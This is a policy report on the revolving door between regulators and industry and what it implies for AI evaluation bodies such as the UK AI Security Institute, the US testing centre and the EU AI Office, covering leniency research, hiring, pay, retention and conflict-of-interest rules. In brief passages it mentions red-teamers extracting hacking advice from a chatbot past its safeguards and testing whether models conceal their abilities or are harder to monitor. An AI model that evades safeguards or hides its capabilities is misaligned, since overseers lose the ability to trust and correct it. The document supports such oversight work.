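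Prachi Mishra and Ariell Reshef (2019) studied central bank governors around the world and found that countries deregulated finance more under governors who had worked in the financial sector. These governors may have brought the industry's outlook with them, as the theory of cultural capture predicts. But a government that already wants to deregulate will probably choose a governor who agrees with it, and a former banker is an obvious candidate.

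Audit regulation looks like a good place to study regulators hired from industry, because the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board needs inspectors who know how large audit firms work, and many of its inspectors used to work for one. Bradley Hendricks and colleagues (2022) studied staff who moved between the board and these firms. According to Duchin and Wang, they found that audit firms hired former board employees after receiving poor inspection reports. The firms may have wanted help fixing their audits or getting a more lenient report next time.

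That finding is about people leaving the board. Researchers would need to know who inspected which audit to learn whether inspectors are easier on the firm that trained them, but the board's public reports don't name the inspectors.

### Examiners who take turns at the same banks

Regulators can be lenient even when nobody changes jobs. Many US banks answer to both a state regulator and a federal one, and the two take turns examining them. As Seru explained in a talk at the Hoover Institution, the authorities fix this rotation in advance. A bank in trouble therefore can't choose the more lenient examiner, and any consistent difference between the two regulators' ratings probably comes from the regulators rather than the bank.

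*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal et al., 2014) compared federal and state examiners who took turns examining the same banks under the same rules. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. More banks failed in states where the state regulator was more lenient relative to the federal one.

Agarwal's team found no support for the idea that state regulators were more lenient because they hoped for jobs in banking. Lucca and colleagues report that more staff left for the private sector from state agencies that gave harsher ratings. State regulators seemed to give more weight to the local economy, where restricting a bank can hurt the businesses that borrow from it, and some had fewer resources.

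Agencies can't prevent leniency just by controlling where their staff work next. A state examiner who never considers a job in banking may still want to protect her town's employers, or may lack the time and training to find what a federal examiner would. Ties to industry can also matter while regulators are still in their posts. In Germany, firms that appointed serving regulators to their boards later faced fewer enforcement actions, according to research that Duchin and Wang cite.

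### Why the findings differ

Most of the studies that could isolate how officials treated a future employer found some leniency toward it. Studies that measured the overall strictness of an official or agency mostly found that industry ties went with greater strictness.

| Study | Officials | Could it isolate the future employer? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabakovic and Wollmann | Patent examiners | Yes | More lenient |
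| *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* | Credit analysts | Yes | Slightly more lenient |
| Kempf | Credit analysts | For a few ratings | More accurate overall, less so on the future employer in the final year |
| *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* | Financial regulators | Through public penalties only | Little sign of leniency |
| deHaan and colleagues | SEC lawyers | No, because law firms weren't the defendants | Stricter |
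| Lucca and colleagues | Bank regulators | No | More departures when enforcement was heavy |
| Duchin and Wang | Agency heads | No | More enforcement |

Overall figures can hide favouritism that affects only a small part of an official's work. Suppose a patent examiner decides 200 applications, ten of them from the firm that will later hire her, and her grant rate for that firm is 8.5 percentage points higher than it would otherwise be. She grants about one extra patent, which raises her overall grant rate by less than half a point, too little for a researcher looking only at that rate to notice.

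Officials' discretion probably affects both how lenient they are and how easily researchers can detect leniency. A patent examiner decides many applications almost alone, whereas an SEC lawyer argues her case in public, under supervisors who would question low damages. Officials have more freedom in choosing which cases to open, but researchers can't see that stage. In the Chicago Booth article, Wollmann suggests that competition is another difference, since a rating agency loses customers if its ratings become unreliable, while the patent office has no competitors.

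Officials' incentive to do favours also depends on what a prospective employer wants, and it is strongest when the employer is also the party they judge. A firm that specialises in fighting the SEC needs lawyers who know how to win, and a bank with a poor risk record needs someone who can improve it. A law firm that files patents also wants skill, but it benefits directly from each patent the examiner grants.

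### Where AI evaluation fits

An AI evaluator might later work for a company she has judged, which makes her more like a credit analyst who joins a company she has rated than an SEC lawyer who joins a law firm. Leniency towards future employers might affect ten out of 200 applications for a patent examiner, but it could affect most of an AI evaluator's work because so few companies build the most advanced models.

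Evaluators have less individual freedom than patent examiners in some ways, because they usually work in teams and a colleague would notice if someone left a failed test out of a report. But colleagues may not notice a lack of effort, such as giving up after a few attempts to make a model misbehave or supplying it with poor tools. Such weak testing is more like a case the SEC never opened than one that reached court.

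AI companies have reasons to value rigour, and if Kempf's results apply to AI, the evaluators they hire will tend to be better than average. The patent study suggests that these evaluators could still be lenient toward a company they hoped to join.

There is little research on AI officials so far. In October 2026 Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* examined 27 former chief AI officers of US federal agencies and found that the job mostly reinforced their existing careers instead of redirecting them. Duchin and Wang found something similar among agency heads, who were more than twice as likely to go to the private sector afterwards if they had worked there before. If evaluators follow the same pattern, those who come from AI companies will be the most likely to return. But chief AI officers mainly oversee their own agency's use of AI, and their next jobs can't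 show whether they favoured anyone.

To measure leniency, AI evaluation bodies would have to record who tested each model, how many attempts they made, which tools they used, and which planned tests they dropped. They would also need to know where each evaluator later worked and, ideally, when they first discussed a job there. Researchers could then compare an evaluator's effort on their future employer's models with their effort on other companies' models, before and after those discussions began. Assigning evaluators to models randomly would prevent them from choosing the companies they liked.

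A second team could repeat some of the tests without seeing the first evaluator's results. If it found more problems than she did in models she had tested for her future employer, but not in other models, favouritism would be a likely cause. If it found more problems in all the models, she was probably less skilled or had less time.

The main obstacle to a similar study of AI evaluators would be the small number of cases. Suppose evaluators normally miss 20 percent of the serious problems that a second team can find, but miss 30 percent in models from a company they later join. Researchers would need roughly 290 problems from each group of models to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. Tabakovic and Wollmann had data on a million patent applications, while an AI evaluation body may test a few dozen models a year and lose only a handful of staff to the companies that made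 them. Several bodies would have to pool their records for years, including confidential results that the companies might not want them to share.

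## Whether AI evaluation bodies can recruit and keep the people they need

Technical staff at the leading AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million a year, far more than a public testing body can offer. The UK has nevertheless built a technical team of about a hundred people in three years. Over the same period, the EU has been slow to fill even ordinary posts, and the US centre lost two directors within a few months in 2026. Pay explains only part of why these bodies have fared differently.

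| | AISI (UK) | CAISSI (US) | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | £66 million a year | $10 million a year | €46.5 million (2025 figure) |
| Staff | More than 100 technical, perhaps 250 in all | "Tiny" | More than 140, about 40 of them in the AI safety unit |
| Pay | Up to £145,000 (about $195,000), more for senior leaders | Unclear | About $55,000 to $120,000, lightly taxed |

### AISI's size and pay

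In August 2025 the AI Security Institute (AISI) said it employed around 250 people, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. AISI's *Equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks* gives a figure of more than 100 technical staff. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported "roughly 100 employees" in May 2026, but that number almost certainly covers only the researchers and engineers, not the staff who work on policy, strategy and operations.

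AISI's technical staff came from AI companies, universities, non-profit laboratories and the intelligence agencies. Those who aren't senior leaders can earn up to £145,000. AISI adds a "technical talent allowance" to their base salary, which lets it pay more than the civil service usually does. Staff can spend the allowance as they like, but AISI's pension contribution is 28.97 percent of the base salary alone. A researcher with a £70,000 base salary and a £75,000 allowance would get about £20,000 a year in pension contributions, instead of the £42,000 she would get if the whole £145,000 were salary.

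The New York Times reported that many of AISI's staff turned down pay packages worth millions to work there. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who leads the team that attacks models' safeguards, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco after leaving Harvard.

### Hiring without open competition

British civil servants are normally hired through fair and open competition, a rule the Civil Service Commission enforces. In 2024 AISI told the Commission that this rule didn't suit the people it wanted to hire, because companies recruited them constantly and they were used to starting a job about a week after applying.

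The law allows exceptions to open competition when the needs of the civil service justify them. AISI's parent department argued that the team had to start work quickly on an urgent goal and that it couldn't find the necessary skills elsewhere in government. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes the "class approval" that the Commission and the department devised. The Commission agrees in advance to exceptions for a type of post, and AISI can then fill a small number of those posts without open competition.

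In return, AISI had to stay within limits on the type of role and how it recruited. Candidates had to pass several technical and behavioural interviews. AISI had to report regularly to the Commission, which monitored its compliance. The Commission also publishes every exception it approves at senior grades (Pay Band 2 and above). Once AISI had shown it could work within these limits, the Commission let the department make more exceptions, and has since offered class approvals to other organisations.

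This favourable account comes from the regulator that approved the scheme, and it quotes a satisfied AISI leader. It doesn't give the number of people AISI hired this way or how long each appointment took. AISI's published process for technical roles involves a written application, one or two skills assessments and two to four interviews, which would be hard to fit into a week.

Open competition exists partly to stop managers from hiring their friends. That risk is greater than usual in a field where a few companies have trained many of the experts, because a manager who came from one of those companies will naturally think of former colleagues first. Interviews can confirm that a former colleague is good at the job, but the manager still won't know who else might have applied. Even without favouritism, a team that hires through its own contacts could end up sharing one company's assumptions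 about which dangers are serious.

Ordinary hiring rules can also hinder recruitment. Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser at AISI, said in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that well-meant practices such as name-blind recruitment and standardised panels can make it harder to spot unusual technical talent. In a specialism with only a few dozen practitioners, a candidate's published work may be the best evidence of skill, but name-blind panels can't look it up.

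### Clearance and promotion

AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas, but it has less freedom over security clearance. According to the AI Security Institute's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, the two lower levels of vetting usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest level usually requires ten. A researcher who moved from California for a two-year post would qualify for the lower levels only at about the time the post ended.

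Not every role at AISI requires vetting, and an expert who is new to the country could do plenty of useful testing without it. But AISI also works with the intelligence agencies on threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Wallich says that slow and restrictive vetting can prevent experts who are new to the country from sharing what they know in classified settings. They may then be unable to discuss a model's capabilities with people who know what attackers are trying to do.

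Wallich also says that rigid promotion rules frustrate staff. A civil servant may have to wait for a vacancy at the next grade, however much she has improved, while an engineer at a company can ask for more money as soon as a rival makes her an offer. The class approvals don't solve this, because they only help AISI hire people.

### CAISSI's year

CAISSI's $10 million is about one-eighth of AISI's annual budget, as ABC News points out. If the centre paid everyone AISI's top rate of about $195,000, the money would cover 51 people and leave nothing for pensions, computers or travel. The centre's staff also went through repeated changes of leader and mission in 2026.

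In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run the centre, but he was out within days. Accounts of why differ. The department told Mitchell (2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*) that it had decided to move in a different direction, and people familiar with the matter said Burns was still completing his entry paperwork when it picked someone else. The Washington Post, as summarised by MeriTalk, reported that he was asked to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic.

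The accounts differ on whether Burns had started the job, but they are otherwise compatible, because the department never explained why it wanted a different direction. Anthropic was in a bitter dispute with the government at the time. It had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and the defence secretary had declared it a supply-chain risk. If the Post is right, Burns lost the job because of his connection with Anthropic. Critics of the revolving door fear that a recruit will favour a former employer, but the White House seems to have objected to Anthropic itself, so a recusal or a sale of shares wouldn't have helped him. His case may discourage other researchers at Anthropic, one of the few places where people learn this work, from taking government jobs.

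The department appointed Chris Fall, who had run the Office of Science at the Energy Department during the first Trump administration. He resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* that the appointment had always been temporary, although the department's April statement had presented him simply as the next director. Arvind Raman, the head of CAISI's parent institute, took over as acting director. The department expected to name a permanent successor within weeks but still hadn't done so by early November.

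Between the two departures, the centre's work also changed. On 2 June President Trump ordered the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities, and let the head of the NSA decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. A week later The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was restricting the centre. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to two White House officials about reports that the centre had orders to stop publishing its findings on advanced models. He asked them to let it publish where possible, because outside researchers build on its results. In August members of Congress were asking why the centre's reports had stopped.

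A ban on publishing makes a testing job less attractive to anyone who will later need another job, and it weakens the incentive to be rigorous that Che described. A tester who finds a dangerous flaw in a model can't show the work to future employers, even if it improved national security. The secrecy may be justified, since a detailed report on how a model breaks into networks could help an attacker. But the centre can't offer high pay to make up for the ban.

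The White House then became more closely involved with the centre. On 12 October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move there and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whom the commerce secretary had invited about six months earlier to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that the centre's staff had been told to report informally to a White House office.

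Critics fear that political appointees will soften or bury the centre's findings to please the industry. Others told the Associated Press that closeness to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Both could happen, but recruits would find it hard to plan a career around the arrangement because the next president, or even the next adviser, could reverse it. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wants Congress to make the centre permanent by law. That would protect its existence but wouldn't stop a White House from choosing its director.

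OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. As a well-known company, OpenAI benefits from a credible government tester, and perhaps from one that stays friendly. But its request suggests that at least one company the centre tests thinks the centre is too weak.

### The EU AI Office's slow hiring

The AI Office has much stronger legal powers than either of the other bodies but has had more trouble than AISI finding people to use them. In the autumn of 2025 it had more than 125 staff and planned to hire another 35 by the end of the year, for a total of about 160. In mid-2026 Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told the European Parliament that it had "more than 140" (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Unless the actual number was well above 140, the office had missed its target by a wide margin.

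Virkkunen also said that the AI safety unit had over 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. In late July, Stan put the number at 36. The two numbers may come from different months, or one may leave out trainees or support staff. The New York Times counted about 40 in September, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). By any of these counts, the unit is less than half the size of AISI's technical team, and it has to enforce the law as well as understand the models.

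Salaries are one reason the EU's AI Office has trouble recruiting. The jobs it advertised in 2025 paid between $55,000 and $120,000. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, told Transformer that these would be good salaries in almost any other field. The EU's rigid pay scales leave little room to offer an exceptional candidate more.

The office also has a smaller pool of candidates. Its staff must be EU citizens and are informally expected to come from a range of the 27 member states. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface said that few European citizens have the right skills, and that those who do often move to the United States or prefer cities such as London and Paris to Brussels.

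Hiring also takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs before the office decides, according to Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger AI safety rules. In autumn 2025 the safety unit still had no head, and the office had no lead scientific adviser, although applications for that post had closed the previous December.

Slow hiring makes the pool of candidates weaker as well as smaller, because the best ones leave first. Suppose ten strong candidates and ten weaker ones apply. Each week, a strong candidate has a 20 percent chance of accepting another job and a weaker one has a 5 percent chance. After one week, about eight of the strong candidates and nine or ten of the weaker ones are still available. After twelve weeks, on average, fewer than one strong candidate and about five weaker ones are left, so even an excellent selection process would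 have almost no strong candidates to choose from.

The office has still drawn some well-qualified people. The safety unit's first member, Jan Brauner, came from the University of Oxford and the research organisation RAND, and others joined from Google and AISI. On 31 July 2026, two days before its enforcement powers took effect, the Commission presented a new team. ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Two months later, The New York Times still found only about 40 people in the safety unit, so most of the 38 either hadn't started or had gone to other parts of the office.

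Outside groups want a much bigger increase. In an open letter, eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission to increase enforcement staff from 36 to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech summary. The summary predicts that a team of the present size will mostly respond to complaints rather than check companies systematically. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had argued in December 2024 that the office's safety and compliance units together needed at least 200 people.

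To reach 160 people by the end of 2030, the team would have to add almost 30 a year. If staff stay for four years on average, it would also have to replace about 25 a year, for a total of around 55 hires annually. In its two recruitment rounds in 2024, the Commission found 27 technology specialists for the whole office. The office can reach the target only if it hires faster or from a wider pool, and more money alone won't achieve either.

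In November three other organisations, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, wrote to EU leaders with a related complaint. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), they pointed out that the act's most demanding obligations rest on what companies declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, for example on evaluation results. The Commission has been asking OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents and about reports that new models are harder to monitor. The office can ask its scientific panel to help judge the answers, but its staff must still recognise when they need that help.

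### How long people stay

None of the three bodies appears to publish how long its technical staff stay, how many leave each year or how many go to AI companies. This is the most important gap in the evidence, because an institute that hires well but loses its staff after a year won't build up much experience. The US drug regulator publishes how many staff join and leave each of its review centres.

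AISI's technical staff grew from about 90 in August 2025 to more than 100 in 2026, but these totals don't show how many people left. It could have hired a dozen people and lost hardly any, or hired fifty and lost forty. A team of 100 needs 50 recruits a year to stay the same size if its members stay for two years on average, and 25 if they stay for four. AISI would need only about five a year if its technical staff left at the rate that consultants found in the FDA's drug centre before the 2025 cuts.

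Changes in AISI's leadership are easier to follow. Its careers page lists Geoffrey Irving, who came from Google DeepMind, as its former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as a former research director. Jade Leung, who had worked at OpenAI, gave up her full-time post as chief technology officer at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. She became AISI's vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). In October, AISI was inviting expressions of interest in the research director job on its job board, where at least two of the other seven listings were for people to lead technical teams.

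AISI also changed its director. Adam Beaumont, formerly of the intelligence agency GCHQ, was running it on an interim basis in May. Henry de Zoete was director by 7 September, when the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to complain that it had waited almost two months for a meeting. He now shares the title with Nate Burnikell, according to the signatures on *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026).

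Two of the recruits from AI companies who did most to establish AISI's reputation no longer hold the posts that made them known. That may be harmless, since researchers on a tour of duty are supposed to leave and Leung is still advising. But senior researchers attract junior ones, who want to learn from them, and AISI loses that advantage while a senior post is unfilled.

Where people go matters as well as how many leave. At least two people left the EU AI Office for AISI in 2025, and Friederike Grosse-Holz moved in the other direction. Wallich went to a non-profit that trains safety researchers. Moves like these keep expertise available to the public even though one agency loses it. A move to an AI company may make that expertise unavailable to the public, and it raises the question of whether the person was lenient with the company beforehand. The known cases are too few to show which kind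 of move is more common.

AISI now competes for staff with firms that have grown up around it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, say that the British industry that tests and certifies AI systems employs 12,500 people. They want AISI to help the industry grow, partly by encouraging firms to adopt Inspect, the institute's free software for running tests. More firms could then hire away AISI's staff, but more applicants to AISI would already know its tools. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against spreading the technical staff, whom they call AISI's "most critical asset", across too many new tasks.

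### What seems to attract people

Comparing the three organisations can rule out some simple explanations, the simplest being that AISI has done better because it pays more. But they differ in almost every respect, so the comparison can't show how much each attraction matters.

At the top of the scale, take-home pay differs little between London and Brussels. After income tax and National Insurance, a £145,000 salary leaves about £89,000, or roughly $119,000, before pension contributions. The best-paid EU jobs advertised in 2025 offered $120,000 with little tax. An experienced researcher who chose AISI over the AI Office probably didn't do so mainly for the money. The gap may be wider for junior staff, since the EU's lowest advertised salary is less than half its highest.

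Neither body can come close to matching what the companies pay. If a researcher could earn $1 million at one of them, raising AISI's top salary from $195,000 to $250,000 would close only 7 percent of the gap. Higher pay would still help recruit people who want to work in government but can't quite afford to, and there may be many of them, but it won't persuade someone who wants to be rich. US financial regulators found it useful to pay above the ordinary government scale, but they were competing with salaries a few times their own, and AI companies can offer far more than that.

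Belief in the mission clearly matters to those who join. People who give up millions to work in government must have a reason other than pay, and FDA staff have also named the agency's mission as a reason for staying. But journalists interview the people who joined, and seldom those who admired the mission but took a company's offer. The EU AI Office has an equally serious mission and the power to fine companies, yet it has grown more slowly. Mission seems to make low pay tolerable, but it helps only with people the agency is allowed to hire and can hire before someone else does.

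Early access to models is a rarer attraction for staff. In April 2026 AISI was the only government body outside the United States to test Anthropic's Mythos model, and it published its findings six days after the company announced the model. A university researcher couldn't have done that work. Access also keeps people's skills current, because they practise on the newest systems. AISI says that it has privileged access to companies' development approaches, but The New York Times reported that its researchers don't receive information about how the top models are trained, so they may know more about what a model does than about how it was made.

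AISI's access to new models also depends on the goodwill of American companies and, increasingly, of the American government. In June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had access to Mythos and another model, Fable, before their release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Another member responded that President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to make both models unavailable to anyone who wasn't a US citizen. In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Politico then reported that the White House had asked companies to keep new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them.

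Access resumed after 17 days. That is too short a break to drive anyone away, but AISI has no legal power to prevent a longer one, and some of its staff could do similar work at an American non-profit or at one of the companies. The AI Office, by contrast, has been able to demand access since August. If it uses that power, it could offer recruits access that AISI can't guarantee.

Computing power also matters, because it lets researchers stay in practice by running large experiments of their own. AISI has priority access to public computing resources worth more than £1.5 billion. CAISI's whole budget would buy very little computing power at commercial prices, although it might be able to use large computers owned by other parts of the US government.

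Political security may help attract staff, even if people notice it only when it disappears. Rishi Sunak set up AISI in 2023, and it has kept its funding under two later prime ministers from a different party. The US centre has had three names in the same period. One director left within days and another within three months, and other agencies have taken over part of its field. Someone considering leaving a well-paid job for two years would want to be fairly sure that the new job would still exist, and still involve testing models, in the second year.

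The comparison with Brussels suggests that quick hiring and freedom to recruit foreigners have helped AISI more than its salaries have. The comparison with Washington suggests that stability and a reasonable budget matter too. AISI also has an advantage that no reform in Brussels or Washington could copy, which is its location in London, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters and many researchers already live.

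### Signs that a body is keeping up

AISI has found serious gaps in the safeguards of every leading model it has tested. This doesn't show that its staff are as good as they need to be, because if every model has serious gaps, a moderately skilled team will find some. The weaknesses they miss are more telling. AISI and its counterparts could count how often somebody else, such as a university group or a criminal, is first to discover a serious weakness in a model they have already tested. If that number rose over several years while outsiders put in no more effort, the evaluation bodies would be falling behind.

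The time a test takes is harder to interpret. Davies's team needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in spring 2026. If the next model took sixty hours, its safeguards might have improved or the team might have got worse. Giving the same model to a strong outside team would help show which had happened.

Figures on recruitment would give an earlier warning, since an agency can lose its best people a year or two before its reports get worse. Each agency could publish the share of its first-choice candidates who accept an offer, how many weeks pass between application and offer, and how long important technical posts stay empty. It should also ask candidates who decline why they did. A larger allowance would help if most mention money, but it would be wasted if most say they had already accepted another job, in which case the agency needs to hire faster.

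The useful figures on departures are how long people stayed, what they specialised in and what kind of employer they joined. An overall departure rate could hide a serious loss. If ten of AISI's hundred technical staff left in a year, the rate would be an unremarkable 10 percent, but those ten might include all four people who knew how to test whether a model was concealing its abilities. Publishing such details for a small team could identify individuals, so the bodies might have to release them as averages over two or three years or give them in confidence to an auditor.

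## Which safeguards protect independence, and what they cost in expertise

A public body that competes with AI companies for staff will lose some candidates with every rule it adds about later jobs or shares, and which candidates it loses depends on the rule. A ban on lobbying matters to a lawyer who plans to represent clients before her old agency. An engineer who wants to go back to training models will hardly notice that ban and will care much more about having to sell her shares.

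### Cooling-off periods

The main US law on leaving federal service is section 207 of Title 18 of the US Code, which dates from 1962. It mostly restricts whom former officials may contact and leaves them free to work where they like. A former official may never contact the government for a new employer about a specific matter she worked on personally. For two years, she also can't contact it about matters she was responsible for in her last year. For one year, senior officials also can't try to influence their old agency about anything, or represent or advise foreign entities. A wilful violation carries up to five years in prison.

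*Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) gives the example of a senior SEC attorney who joins a law firm. For a year she can't write to the SEC for a client or attend a meeting with its staff, but she can tell her new colleagues what to say in those letters and meetings. These limits can still stop a former official from doing a job that consists of dealing with the agency. *Don't Get Stuck in the Revolving Door* (Covington, 2025), a law firm's guide for employers, warns that some companies hire an official and only then learn that she can't do the most important parts of her work.

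Section 207 therefore does more to stop former officials from using their contacts than to stop serving officials from going easy on a future employer. A tester at the US government's AI testing centre could join a developer soon after clearing its model, as long as she didn't handle the developer's dealings with the centre. Another federal law would have required her to withdraw from work affecting the company once she began negotiating for the job, but not while she was only hoping for an offer. The rules would deter few engineers, because they restrict little of the work engineers do.

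Congress made a stricter rule for bank examiners in 2004. A senior examiner who had continuing responsibility for a bank during at least two months of her last year at the agency can't take paid work from that bank for a year after she leaves. The rule directly addresses the concern that an examiner may hope for a job at a bank she oversees. It only slightly limits her job options, since thousands of other banks can still hire her.

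The same rule would be much harsher in AI. If an evaluator had led tests of models from all the leading companies, a one-year ban would shut her out of all of them. Someone who could earn $1 million at a company would lose about $800,000 by waiting a year on AISI's top salary, and her skills might fade in the meantime. An agency could soften the rule by assigning each evaluator to only one or two companies at a time, so that the others could still hire her. It could also shorten the ban and pay evaluators while they wait. If 20 people a year left AISI for AI companies and each first spent six months on full pay, at £145,000 a year, the cost would be £1.45 million, or about 2 percent of AISI's budget.

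The UK's Business Appointment Rules can delay a civil servant's move to an outside job or attach conditions to it, such as a ban on lobbying, but they carry no criminal penalties. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) advised on the most senior cases until the government closed it in October 2025. Its former chair, Eric Pickles, called it "dead in the water, next to useless" (Markson, 2025, *Revolving-doors shakeup*). The prime minister's independent adviser on ministerial standards now handles former ministers' cases, and the Civil Service Commission handles those of officials at director general level and above (Scottish Government, *Employment after government*). Departments generally decide about everyone else. Few of AISI's testers are likely to be senior enough for the Commission to handle their cases.

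The change does put one body in charge of the rules on both joining and leaving, at least for senior posts. A minister told Parliament that this would let people considering a civil service career know in advance what restrictions might apply when they left (Parallel Parliament, 2025). AI researchers may accept a six-month wait they know about from the start but turn down a job whose exit terms will only be decided years later.

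### Officials who keep their pay down

The US bars officials from contacting their former agency for one year after they leave if their basic pay was at least 86.5 percent of a deputy cabinet secretary's. In 2021 the threshold was $172,400, and officials paid even slightly less were exempt. Kalmenovitz and colleagues used this cutoff to find out how many officials protect their chances of getting a job in industry while they are still in government.

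They obtained 22 million federal payroll records for 2004 to 2021. Each record covers one person in one year, although the abstract refers to 22 million employees. They could follow about 2.9 million people over time. For each of 166 agencies, they estimated how many employees would have earned each salary if the threshold didn't exist, by fitting a smooth curve to salaries further from the threshold and allowing for the usual clusters at the top of pay grades.

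In 33 agencies, more people than expected earned just under the threshold, and fewer than expected earned just over it. These agencies include the SEC and the main federal regulators of banks and derivatives. Another 133 agencies, including the FAA and the Environmental Protection Agency, had no clear cluster. The 33 agencies tended to be more independent of elected politicians, and the industries that lobbied them paid better.

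The economists estimate that in these agencies, about half of the staff whose pay would otherwise have been just above the threshold respond to it. Only 4.3 percent of the agency employees they could follow ever had a salary less than $5,000 below the threshold. They also estimate that the typical official at the margin would give up $6,388 a year to stay below it. That is 7.4 percent of the average agency salary but less than 4 percent of the threshold salary, which is closer to what these officials earn.

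The economists' model explains why someone would accept the loss. In its simplest form, the largest share of her pay that an official will give up is

λ × θ × τ ÷ (*r* − *μ*)

λ is the official's yearly chance of an industry offer, θ is the job's value to her as a multiple of her current pay, and τ is the fraction of that value she would lose under the ban. Dividing by *r* − *μ*, the discount rate minus the growth rate of pay, converts a yearly loss into a lifetime one. Suppose an official earning $170,000 could earn $255,000 in industry. If *r* − *μ* is 5 percent, the industry career is worth $5.1 million to her today. A ban that reduced its value by 1.25 percent would cost her $63,750. With a one in ten chance of an offer this year, she would give up as much as $6,375 in salary to avoid the ban.

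Several checks suggest that officials stay below the threshold on purpose. The SEC's staff were exempt from the ban from 2003 until 2014, and the cluster there appears only after the exemption ended. When the economists repeated the analysis with a false threshold $20,000 lower, they found clusters in only two agencies. Promotions and pay rises became rarer as people approached the real threshold from below, but bonuses, which don't count towards it, did not become rarer. People who had stopped just short of the threshold were later more likely to leave government and, if they left, more than twice as likely as the average leaver to become lobbyists.

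Wirsching's *Sorting for K Street* found the same behaviour in Congress. A 2007 law barred former staff who had earned at least 75 percent of a member's salary from lobbying their old employers for a year, and staff salaries then began to cluster below that level.

Kalmenovitz and colleagues also looked for leniency, and found that the 33 agencies issued fewer rules than the others and that their rules required less paperwork. Staff job prospects may not explain this, because agencies that regulate finance differ from the rest of government in many other ways. The SEC provides a better test. After the ban took effect there in 2014, attorneys above the threshold had less to gain from leaving, and they became more active in enforcement. This is consistent with the finding that SEC lawyers who later joined law firms had won larger damages, because damages don't measure how many cases a lawyer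 starts.

The economists then used their estimates to predict the effects of other rules. Extending the ban to two years would reduce leniency by 0.5 percent and recruitment by 0.13 percent. Abolishing it would increase leniency by 1.7 percent and recruitment by 0.2 percent. These predictions depend heavily on the model. An earlier draft, which Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door* (2023) summarises, found clusters in 13 agencies instead of 33 and predicted that doubling the ban's length would reduce leniency by 2 percent. In both drafts the effects are small, partly because officials can avoid the ban by staying below the threshold. The economists suggest that better internal governance might achieve more.

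Officials in the study who stopped short of the pay threshold had received almost 30 percent more promotions than comparable colleagues, and larger bonuses. A rule based on pay therefore gives some of an agency's best people a reason to refuse senior posts, and this loss of expertise wouldn't show up in a count of recruits. An AI evaluation body could avoid the problem by basing its rule on duties, as the bank examiner law does. If a ban depends on whose models a tester judged, she can't escape it by turning down a pay rise.

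### Selling shares and stepping aside

Cooling-off rules don't resolve the conflict of interest when a recruit owns shares in a company. She can either sell the shares or keep them and withdraw from decisions about the company, which is called recusal.

In June 2023, the technology investor Ian Hogarth became the first chair of what is now AISI. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, he held stakes in four companies within the scope of AISI's work: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. Under terms agreed with the UK government, he sold the first three and arranged to receive no personal gain from his Stability AI shares. He also sold a stake in Faculty, another AI company, though the department didn't consider it a conflict.

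Hogarth received the June 2023 price for his Anthropic shares, whatever they were worth when he sold them. Without this condition, he could have profited from any rise in Anthropic's value between his appointment and the sale, including a rise that his own decisions had helped to cause. The condition can be expensive. Anthropic's valuation rose from about $4 billion in 2023 to $183 billion in September 2025, so anyone who sold at the 2023 price missed most of that gain.

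The sale didn't end all his ties to the industry. Hogarth remained a partner at Plural, an investment firm, but agreed to stay out of its decisions about companies within AISI's scope. He also agreed to withdraw from government purchasing decisions involving companies he had an interest in, and not to share confidential information with his outside businesses. The department could hardly have asked a part-time chair to give up his career, but it had to trust him to keep the two jobs separate in his thinking.

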